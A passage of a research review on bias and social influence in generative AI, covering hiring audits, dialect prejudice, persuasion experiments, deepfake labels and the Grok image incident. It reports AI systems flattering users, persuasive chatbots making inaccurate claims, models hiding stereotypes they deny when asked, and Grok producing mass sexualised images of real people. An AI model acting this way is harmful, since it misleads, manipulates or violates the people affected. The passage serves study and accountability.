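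For text, the researchers examined GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model. They measured how close its numerical representations of 3,495 occupations and roles were to those of sentences about women or men and about young or old people. Occupations more associated with men also tended to be more associated with older people, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models showed the same pattern. The measure cannot be converted into years, and it may partly reflect rank, since "intern" suggests youth and "chairman of the board" suggests age.

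### An experiment with image searches

The team then tested whether such pictures affect beliefs. In November 2023, 459 Americans each estimated the average age of people in 22 occupations. Before estimating, one group searched Google Images for a picture of each occupation and uploaded it, while the control group searched for unrelated things, such as apples and guitars.

Participants who uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who uploaded a picture of a man. Compared with the control group, those who uploaded a woman's picture gave estimates 1.75 years lower, and those who uploaded a man's gave estimates 0.64 years higher. These two gaps add up to about 2.4 years rather than 5.46, although the paper describes all three figures as comparisons within the same occupation. Participants also chose their own pictures, so the comparison between women's and men's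 pictures is not fully randomized.

A more cautious estimate accounts for existing beliefs. Control participants who thought an occupation was mostly female estimated the average age of its workers to be 2.15 years lower than those who thought it was mostly male. Among participants who searched for pictures of occupations, the gap between women's and men's pictures was 0.84 years wider than that.

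Guilbeault and colleagues also write that the searches amplified bias in hiring preferences. Their main evidence is that control participants recommended older recruits for occupations they considered more male, with a correlation of 0.58. These participants had not searched for pictures of the occupations, so the correlation reflects an existing preference, not an effect of the search.

### What ChatGPT wrote and how it graded it

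In June 2024, the researchers had ChatGPT, running the small model GPT-4o mini, write résumés for 54 occupations. They used 16 women's names and 16 men's names, matched for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. ChatGPT wrote 20 résumés for each combination of name and occupation, 34,560 in total. The prompt asked for a date of birth, a graduation date and years of relevant experience.

In résumés written by ChatGPT, applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger than those with men's names. They also had graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 fewer years of experience. The women were still 1.3 years younger when ChatGPT chose the name and gender itself.

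The gap is larger than the one in the American workforce but smaller than those in the celebrity photographs. Nobody compared it with ChatGPT's training data. The gap matters less to applicants who supply their own dates than to people who ask ChatGPT for sample résumés, perhaps for a training course or to test other software.

ChatGPT then scored nearly 40,000 of its own résumés from 1 to 100. Scores rose by about 0.04 points per year of the applicant's age, and the yearly increase was about 0.04 points larger for men than for women. Older men therefore got the highest scores, though women outscored men among the youngest applicants.

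These effects are small. At 0.04 points per year, the 1.6-year age gap accounts for less than a tenth of a point. The test also cannot separate biased grading from biased writing, because ChatGPT did not grade identical résumés under different names. Older applicants' résumés usually listed more experience, which is a legitimate reason for a higher score.

### Stereotypes that a model rejects when asked

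A model can reject a stereotype when asked about it directly and still apply it when the cue is indirect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) showed this in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the "matched guise" experiment from linguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers, by giving language models written text instead of recordings.

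They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and a standard English translation of each. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The researchers put each version into a prompt such as "a person who says … tends to be" and recorded the probability the model gave to words like "intelligent" or "lazy" as the next word. The prompt never mentioned race. For each trait, they calculated:

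association = average of log [p(trait | African American English) ÷ p(trait | standard English)]

If the dialect makes no difference, the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is 0. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the first version and 1% after the second, the logarithm is positive, so the model associates laziness with the dialect. The researchers repeated the test with unmatched tweets, because people who write in different dialects tend to write about different things, and got similar results.

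The 12 models ranged from GPT-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4, so the results are dated. Three of the five adjectives that the older models linked most strongly to the dialect were "ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid", which white American students had also chosen for African Americans in a 1933 survey. But when the researchers asked about African Americans directly, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives, such as "brilliant".

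The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, they convicted in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. Courts don't decide cases on one tweet, so these percentages show that dialect can affect a model's decisions, but not how often it would do so in practice.

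Hofmann and colleagues attribute the results to a gap in training. Text from the web contains both open racism and mockery of the dialect. Developers filter out the open racism, and human raters mark it down, but the usual training examples don't teach a model to treat two dialects equally. A general bias against dialects or unusual spelling does not explain the results well, because Appalachian English and text with random errors did not have the same effect.

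A comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, supports this explanation. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the stated stereotypes rose from 0.22 in GPT-3 to 1.05 in GPT-3.5, while that of the hidden stereotypes rose slightly, from −1.15 to −1.03. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it shows why a polite answer about a group is poor evidence of equal treatment.

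### Dialect in newer models

The prejudice persists in later models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, between January and March 2026. He asked them yes-or-no questions about short texts that were identical except for a name or a dialect.

All 19 models called people with Black and Arab names hireable more often than people with white names, by an average of 3.1 and 7.6 percentage points respectively. But all 19 called the writer of an introduction hireable less often when it was in African American English, by 30.5 points on average. The dialect comparison used only 15 pairs of introductions, and the researcher had systematically inserted features of the dialect into them, so ordinary writing might have a smaller effect. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why the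 results for all 19 models went in the same direction.

Törnberg suggests that developers correct the biases that are easiest to check. Anyone can swap "Emily" for "Lakisha" and compare the answers, but few people think to swap dialects. Even for names, the correction seems narrow, because most of the models that favoured Black names for hiring also rated people with those names as less self-disciplined and more aggressive.

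In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate Hofmann and colleagues' matched tweets on 12 traits, first one at a time and then in pairs. All three rated the standard version as more articulate even when they saw the tweets separately. Most gaps between the ratings grew when the models saw the tweets in pairs, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect size rose by 52%. The increase is relevant to hiring because employers usually compare applicants.

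Telling the models which dialect they were reading often made the gaps in side-by-side comparisons even larger. The researchers present this as contrary to the earlier finding that stated bias is milder, but the tests differ. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing the dialect, whereas this test added a label to text already written in it. A model could easily answer the direct question politely and still give the labeled text a biased rating.

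Kondapally and colleagues also trained one model to give both versions the same ratings. The training narrowed the gap for about half of the traits when the model rated tweets separately, but helped inconsistently when the model compared tweets.

### Hiring tests that point in different directions

Simulated hiring tests have variously found bias in favour of men, bias in favour of women, and no clear bias. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) modelled their test on field experiments with real employers. They gave 14 models pairs of invented applicants, identical except for their names, for real American job advertisements. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

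GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443, an advantage of 2.1 percentage points for white names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) found a gap of the same size when they sent about 83,000 applications to real employers. The 13 later models either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

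A small overall gap can hide many individual differences. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names by 3 points, but changing the name changed its answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these changes cancelled out in the average. Some probably came from particular names and had little to do with race, but an applicant could still lose an interview because of them.

Other tests find a preference for women. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) cites Rozado's test of 22 models on 70 professions, in which nearly all the models favoured women. Race and gender can also interact. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that An and colleagues (2025) tested leading models on more than 360,000 résumés, and the models scored Black men lower and Black women higher.

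*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models rated women as more qualified and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them than for otherwise identical men. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés in versions that differed in gender and ethnicity. Every model's estimates were higher for the male versions, by an average of 1.0% to 2.8%.

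These studies use some of the same models, so differences between models cannot explain all the disagreement. GPT-4o mini, which wrote the résumés for Guilbeault and colleagues, appears in at least three of the other studies.

| Study | What differed | Task | Result for GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilbeault and colleagues | Woman's or man's name | Write a résumé | Women 1.6 years younger |
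| Gao and colleagues | Black or white name | Decide on an interview | Black names favoured by 0.6 points |
| Törnberg | Black or white name | Judge hireability | Black names favoured |
| Törnberg | Dialect | Judge hireability | Standard English favoured |
| Keita and colleagues | Gender cues and wording | Estimate a salary | About $900 a year more for men |

### How prompts, names and tasks change the result

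The same model could favour women when deciding whom to interview and men when estimating salaries, because the two tasks draw on different associations. The interview question resembles a well-known test for discrimination, and developers have good reason to train models to answer it carefully. A salary estimate also draws on what the model has learned about real pay, including that women earn less on average.

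How a résumé signals gender also matters. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns, but also some of the wording, using words like "empathetic" for women and "decisive" for men. To separate the two, they took 300 résumés and also combined each gender's name, title and pronouns with the other gender's wording. This splits the total gap into the effect of the identity details and the effect of the wording.

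The male wording raised the salary in all eight combinations of four models and two recruiter roles. The male name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four, where they accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the gap between the men's and women's versions. Some of the wording might justify higher pay, since the men's versions included phrases such as "technical lead" and the women's included "people manager". The overall gap of 1.0% to 2.8% is therefore not the effect of gender alone.

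Names complicate the comparison because they also suggest education, income and citizenship. Gao and colleagues took theirs from lists in well-known field experiments. This makes it easier to compare the model with human employers, but these names, and the bias they are supposed to reveal, have been discussed in public for years. A model might treat them more carefully than names from real applications.

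Changing the prompt can change the result even when the applicants stay the same. Keita and colleagues found that describing the recruiter as a senior expert with fairness training narrowed the gender gap for some models and widened it for others. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks, in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. The models then favoured Black and female applicants by up to 12 percentage points in interview rates.

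Gao and colleagues conclude that hiring bias has reversed direction between generations of models. This is plausible for interview decisions based on names, although only one model represents the older generation. The results on salaries and dialect show that the conclusion does not hold for hiring in general.

### What the tests can show about real employers

A simulated test is good at establishing cause. If two applications differ only in a name and the model's answers differ consistently, the name caused the difference. The test can also be repeated thousands of times at low cost, which makes small effects measurable. An employer could run it on its own software, with its own prompt and past vacancies, and find problems before they affect any applicant.

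Published tests leave out much of real hiring. Keita and colleagues' prompts named no vacancy, budget or competing applicants, and nobody got or lost a job. A real employer may combine a model's score with other software, a minimum requirement and a recruiter's judgement, which can widen or erase small gaps. A one-point difference hardly matters if every qualified applicant gets an interview, but it can decide who gets one if hundreds of applicants have almost the same score and only the top ten go through.

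Having a person make the final decision does not reliably protect against a model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* describes an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés using a simulated AI whose recommendations favored some races. They followed the recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was only moderate.

Researchers could get better evidence about employers by sending matched applications to companies that use such software, as Kline, Rose and Walters did with large employers. This would measure the combined effect of the model, the employer's rules and its staff, but it would not show which of them caused a gap.

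In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The court will need evidence of how Workday's own software treated the people who applied. Tests in which recent chatbots favour Black and female names do not refute the claims, because they examined different software and used invented applicants. The applicants in each of Gao and colleagues' pairs were also the same age, so those comparisons could not measure age bias.

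## Experiments on how generated content changes people's judgements

Audits and hiring tests measure what models produce. To measure whether that output changes what people think, researchers usually show generated content to one group and something neutral to another, then compare the groups' judgements. These experiments have found clear effects from generated pictures, arguments and videos. Most measured the effects within minutes and among paid volunteers, so the size of the effects in everyday life is much less certain.

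### A feedback loop between people and a biased model

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether a model that learns a small bias from people can pass a larger one back to them. Bias here means a systematic error in one direction. Their main experiment had three stages:

1. Fifty people each saw 100 sets of 12 faces, for half a second per set, and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.
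2. The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers. When it judged new sets, it answered "more sad" 65% of the time.
3. Another 50 people first did the task alone and answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. They then judged 300 more sets, and after each answer they saw the network's answer and could change their own.

In the third stage, people gave an answer for each set before they saw the network's. They answered "more sad" 56.3% of the time on average, rising to 61.4% in the last of six blocks. People were therefore learning the network's bias, not just copying its answers.

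The network amplified the bias because people's answers were inconsistent, matching the correct answer only 63% of the time. When the faces provide few reliable clues, a network can still improve its predictions by favouring the more common answer. Glickman and Sharot tested this by training the network on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad". It then answered "more sad" every time, which is the best strategy for such labels. This strategy is right 53% of the time, whereas giving the two answers in a random 53–47 mix would be right only 50.2% of the time. When the researchers instead used correct labels and switched 3% of them, the network's bias stayed at 3 points.

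The bias did not grow when people replaced the network. A second group that learned from the first group's answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, and a third group that saw the second group's answers showed no significant change. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the network, but in only 11% of disagreements with another person. The researchers also ran one version that presented the network's answers as a person's and another that presented a person's answers as an AI's. Bias grew in both, but less than when people knowingly worked with the network, so both the network's stronger bias and people's respect for AI contributed to the growth.

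The experiment ran the feedback loop only once, without training a new network on the third group's answers, so the paper's "snowball effect" is an extrapolation. The original bias also came partly from inexperience. The first group answered "more sad" 56.7% of the time in the first quarter of the task and 51.9% after that, so the network learned from an error that people were already correcting.

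A second experiment shows that the influence can also be helpful. The researchers asked 120 people to estimate what percentage of moving dots went to the right. An algorithm that overestimated the percentage by 25 points shifted people's estimates by about 2 points, while one that was always accurate cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more, although the two had equal influence by the researchers' measures.

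### Pictures of financial managers

Faces and dots have little social importance, so Glickman and Sharot also used pictures from Stable Diffusion, which usually shows people in well-paid jobs as white men. When they prompted it for a headshot of a financial manager, 85% of the pictures showed white men, although men of all races hold only 44.3% of these jobs in the United States.

The experiment had 100 participants. In each of 100 rounds, they saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups (white, Asian and Black), and clicked on the person most likely to be a financial manager. One group then looked at images of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, about as long as people look at a picture on a phone. The control group looked at fractals (abstract geometric patterns). Both groups then repeated the first task.

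| Pictures shown between the two tasks | Chose the white man before | Chose the white man after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's financial managers | 32.4% | 38.2% | +5.8 points |
| Fractals | 28.4% | 27.3% | −1.1 points |

The two average changes differed by about 7 points (95% confidence interval 1 to 13). This is a little under half a standard deviation (d = 0.46), close to what researchers conventionally call a medium effect. A follow-up experiment with a slightly different task replicated the finding.

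The wide interval means the true effect could be very small. The groups also started 4 points apart, a gap more than half the size of the effect. Participants may have taken the pictures as a hint about the expected answer, because the researchers said the pictures showed financial managers and then asked who looked like one. The question has no definitive right answer, although Glickman and Sharot estimate from population data that "the white man" is wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people's answers moved towards what the pictures showed than that their answers became less accurate.

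Participants made their second set of choices soon after seeing the pictures, and the researchers did not test them again. Glickman and Sharot acknowledge that the effect may fade, but argue that even a temporary one could matter because so many people see generated pictures. Their argument is reasonable if people keep seeing similar pictures, but less convincing for hiring decisions, where an employer can also consider a person's qualifications.

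### How chatbots change political opinions

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied chatbots that tried to persuade people, unlike Stable Diffusion's pictures, which influenced people without making an argument. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared the participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

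The average effect was 9.4 points. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. The table lists the other factors that made a difference.

| Change | Added persuasive effect |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 points |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 points |
| Choosing replies with a reward model, open models | 2.3 points |
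| Choosing replies with a reward model, commercial models | 0.6 points |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 points |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 points |

The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, so the difference between them probably comes from later training. The reward model was a separate model, trained on earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change somebody's mind. At each turn, it selected the best of at least 12 possible replies. Using the reward model raised the score of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Companies that can't afford the largest models can therefore still build persuasive chatbots.

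Using personal information to tailor messages to each voter, which many people worry about, added less than half a point. Techniques from psychology did not help much either. Two of them, moral reframing (putting an argument in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a method built on sympathetic listening), worked less well than the plain instruction "Be as persuasive as you can". The most effective instruction was to provide many facts, which raised the average effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points.

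Across the instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. This is only a correlation, and an imprecise one, because instructions also change a chatbot's tone and structure. If the claims themselves persuade people, chatbots would have an advantage over humans, who cannot recall dozens of facts in a few seconds. Hackenburg and colleagues suggested that AI could surpass even elite human persuaders, and the title of a later paper reports such a result, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026).

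### Why more persuasive chatbots were less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but the share was lower in many of the more persuasive settings. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its share of accurate claims was also 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version. Using the reward model with open models lowered the share of accurate claims by only 2.2 points.

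The falsehoods themselves do not seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the falsehoods is that a model told to supply more and more facts runs out of those it can produce reliably and starts to guess. The reward model had also learned to favour persuasive replies, with no separate reward for accuracy.

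The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the most persuasive combination of settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. With those settings, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or six or seven, were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36% to 42% of the original change. The follow-up covered only the first experiment, so it did not test whether changes from the most persuasive and least accurate settings last as long.

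The main reason to doubt large effects outside the laboratory is that people have to start a long political conversation with a chatbot and keep it going. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this objection themselves. Their participants were paid, although they only had to stay for two turns and averaged seven, or nine minutes. Voters at home have other things to do, and many care little about politics. They also hear from the other side, whereas each participant's chatbot argued for only one position.

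The choice of issue also matters. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, found that a single AI-written message moved Americans' views by 9.74 points. They chose policies that people rarely discuss, such as importing medicines, because opinions about them are easier to change. The figure is therefore not a good estimate of how much a message would change opinions on abortion or a well-known candidate. It also compares participants' views before and after reading a message, with no comparison group that read nothing.

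Chatbots can also influence people by agreeing with them. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that flattering answers can make users less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair the relationship. Users also preferred the flattering chatbots and trusted them more, which gives companies a reason to keep the flattery.

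### Better stories that are more alike

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked people to write short stories and gave some of them access to ideas from a language model. Stories written with this help were rated more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and less creative writers benefited most. But these stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

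Doshi and Hauser compare writing stories with a model's help to a social dilemma. No individual writer has a reason to refuse the help, because she gets the full benefit of a better story and bears only a tiny part of the loss of variety. Suppose that 100 writers ask a model for an idea, and it suggests a lonely lighthouse keeper to 30 of them. Each of the 30 may write a better story than she would have alone, but 30 of the 100 stories will be about lighthouse keepers.

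According to *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, a 2026 review of this research, a likely cause is that generated text converges on the most probable ideas and phrases. People who ask one model similar questions are therefore likely to get similar ideas.

There is less evidence than the number of papers on the subject suggests. Two reviews from 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* and *Creativity beyond the isolated mind*, discuss the gain for individuals and the loss of variety, but for the loss they rely mainly on Doshi and Hauser's experiment. They offer interpretation but no new measurements. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* also stresses that the effects depend on the user's expertise, the prompts and how much of the output people keep. For example, a writer who asks for 20 ideas and rejects the obvious ones may end up with a more unusual story than she would have written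 alone.

The experiment compared one set of short stories, so it doesn't show whether writers would keep producing similar work after they stopped using the model. In everyday use, people also choose between several models and give them different information. Similarity matters little for routine letters and instructions, but it could do harm where people need many different ideas, such as when a company asks its staff for product ideas and most of the staff consult the same chatbot.

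### The liar's dividend

Realistic fakes can deceive people, but they also help people who want to deny something real. A politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that AI made it. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this advantage the liar's dividend, as the Brennan Center's *Deepfakes, Elections, and Shrinking the Liar's Dividend* explains. They argue that it grows as the public learns how realistic deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered recordings of people) have become. Teaching people about fakes could therefore make false denials more believable.

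Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the effect of politicians falsely calling a scandal fake news in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They proposed that such a denial could create uncertainty about what is true or rally core supporters against the politician's opponents. Williamson, in *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability*, reports that politicians who made these false claims kept more support among voters of different parties than those who apologised or stayed silent. In another of the experiments, fact-checking removed the advantage.

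The denials worked less well when there was video evidence of the scandal. This matters because the theory is largely about recordings, and the results suggest that people still trusted video more than a written report. But the paper first appeared in February 2024, and video generators have improved since then, so a denial might work better now. The experiments also measured support in a survey, while in a real scandal journalists and opponents would keep challenging the denial for weeks.

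Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this more directly in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. Participants watched a fictional official admit to taking a bribe in one experiment and a fictional vegan influencer confess to eating meat in another. Some saw a real recording of an actor and others a deepfake with the same script. Before the video, some read a warning that it "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", even if it was real. The table shows how many participants thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

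| Video | Warning | Official | Influencer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | None | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Deepfake | Flagged as a deepfake | 47.1% | 56.0% |
| Real | None | 89.7% | 83.3% |
| Real | Falsely flagged as a deepfake | 65.8% | 78.9% |

The false warning considerably weakened the evidence against the official, as the theory of the liar's dividend predicts, but had little effect in the influencer's case. Each condition had only 34 to 60 participants, so chance may explain part of this difference. Clark and Lewandowsky also used the official's video to test a general warning that deepfakes exist. This warning made participants less sure of his guilt, even when the video was real, although it did not make them think the video was fake. The researchers therefore advise against general warnings.

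The correct warnings were only partly effective. About half of the people told a video was a deepfake still used it as evidence of guilt, compared with 10.4% in a control group that saw the official's video with the confession obscured by noise. Even among participants who believed the influencer's video was fake, 50% relied on it.

Another possible explanation is that participants judged the characters within the fictional story, just as viewers of a crime film consider the murderer guilty even though they know an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky cannot rule this out. They also asked their questions straight after the video, so the results do not show whether people would remember the warning or the confession longer.

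### What labels on AI content do

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. Users must also label deepfakes and any AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy* reports that deepfake labels had no such grace period, so both duties now apply in full. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* sets out ways to comply and offers an optional EU icon. It takes account of special rules for artistic and satirical works and for text under human editorial control.

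People treat an "AI-generated" label as a clue to whether a picture's message is true, although the label describes only how the picture was made. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans posts with AI images that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. In the first of two experiments, the label "AI-Generated" reduced belief in a post's claim by 0.14 standard deviations, and the label "Manipulated" reduced it by 0.27. The "AI-Generated" label did not significantly change how willing people were to share the post. Participants rated their belief after an unrelated task, so the effect survived a short distraction, but the researchers did not test whether it lasted longer.

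Every image in those experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as a success. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) also included true claims and human-made images. In this study, 1,354 people in the EU and the United States judged 24 posts. Labels raised the chance of correctly rejecting a false claim with an AI image from 82.1% to 84.9%. But people also became more likely to reject true claims with AI images and to believe false claims with unlabelled, human-made images.

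The researchers measured the ability to tell true claims from false ones as:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that a participant accepts, F is the share of false claims they accept, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A person who accepts true and false claims equally often scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. At those scores, someone with no general leaning towards "true" or "false" would be right about 59% of the time without labels and 58% with them. The loss is tiny and only just statistically significant, but the labels did not make people better judges overall.

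Text labels have similar side effects. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that the label made people doubt even true headlines, because they assumed AI had written the article without human help. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) confirmed in a representative sample of British adults that labels lower perceived accuracy but have limited other effects.

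Labels seem to do even less against persuasive arguments. Gallegos and colleagues told some readers that an "expert AI model" had written the message they read, told others that a human expert had, and told a third group nothing about the author. The AI label changed the message's effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label. The 95% confidence interval, from −1.73 to 1.96, rules out a large average effect but not one of a point or two. The word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI, and the researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages.

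This result is compatible with the findings on images. A photograph is evidence partly because a camera recorded something that happened, so learning that AI made the image removes a reason to believe it. An argument can be equally good whoever wrote it. An AI label therefore does little to protect readers from a persuasive chatbot whose facts are wrong, and they would need to check the claims themselves. It also does little to protect people shown in sexualised fakes, who can be harmed even when every viewer knows the picture is fake.

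Labels help only if viewers see them. Survey experiments put them directly beside the content, but on real platforms a screenshot can remove the information about a picture's origin from the file, as Höltervennhoff and colleagues point out. Honest users also have a reason to avoid labels. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed their use of AI were trusted less, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. People who hide their use of AI avoid this loss of trust unless others find out.

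## Grok's sexualised images of real people

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X had the chatbot Grok undress a great many people in photographs. Elon Musk's company xAI owns X and makes Grok, which has its own public account there. Grok's new image-editing feature launched on 29 December 2025, according to the Scottish politics magazine Holyrood. Users could now ask Grok's account to alter a photograph, and the account posted the result in public.

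### From launch to restrictions

On 31 December, Musk shared a generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in their *New York Times* investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from then to 8 January. Musk's post cannot account for all of this fourteenfold rise, because the feature was only two days old when he shared the picture.

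*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reported on 3 January that a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards". It is unclear whether anyone at xAI wrote it. An X spokesperson, quoted by TechSpot, said that people who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face "the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement over four days that month, without mentioning the sexualised images.

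On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image generation by Grok's account to paying users. On 14 January it announced that no user, paying or not, could have the account edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing. According to Futurism, X also promised to block such pictures in places where they were illegal.

Grok's account then largely ignored requests to show people in bikinis, but the restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit generated content was still on the Grok platform. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

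### How many pictures

Three groups estimated how much of Grok's output was sexual.

| Source | Pictures examined | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 525,000, from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised pictures of women | at least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised pictures of anyone | 65% |
| AI Forensics | more than 20,000, published 5 January | People in minimal clothing | 53% |

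The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that Musk had sued over earlier research on X, drew its 20,000 pictures at random. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised, including 101 that probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaling up to the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in those 11 days gives about 3 million sexualised pictures, including about 23,000 of children.

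For a random sample of this size, chance alone would rarely move the 65% by more than 0.7 percentage points. The estimate for children is less precise because it depends on only 101 pictures. Its 95% interval runs from about 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, describes the figure as "at least 23,000" images of child sexual abuse, but 23,000 is the middle of the range, and the CCDH did not apply a legal definition.

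The definition of a sexualised image matters more to interpreting the 3 million estimate than sampling error does. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the CCDH counted realistic pictures of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, as well as pictures showing sexual poses or fluids. The CCDH did not look at the requests, so the total includes pictures of people who never existed and perhaps of users who asked for pictures of themselves. Musk's bikini picture would presumably count too. The estimate therefore doesn't measure how many people were victims or how many images were illegal.

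Still, the estimates are fairly close when they measure similar things. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) found that 81% of the people in minimal clothing appeared to be women, which works out at about 43% of all the pictures, close to the *New York Times* figure. It also found that 2% of pictures showed somebody who looked 18 or younger, but this includes 18-year-olds and children in ordinary clothes.

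For comparison, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023, according to Conger and colleagues. They found that the people whose images Grok had altered included popular musicians, actresses and seemingly ordinary users of X. Of the 101 pictures of children the CCDH found, 29 were still in public posts on 15 January.

The Internet Watch Foundation's *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) describes more extreme material that the foundation's researchers saw on a dark web forum, including topless pictures of girls. The evidence that Grok made this material comes from the forum's users.

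### Investigations in Britain, the EU and the United States

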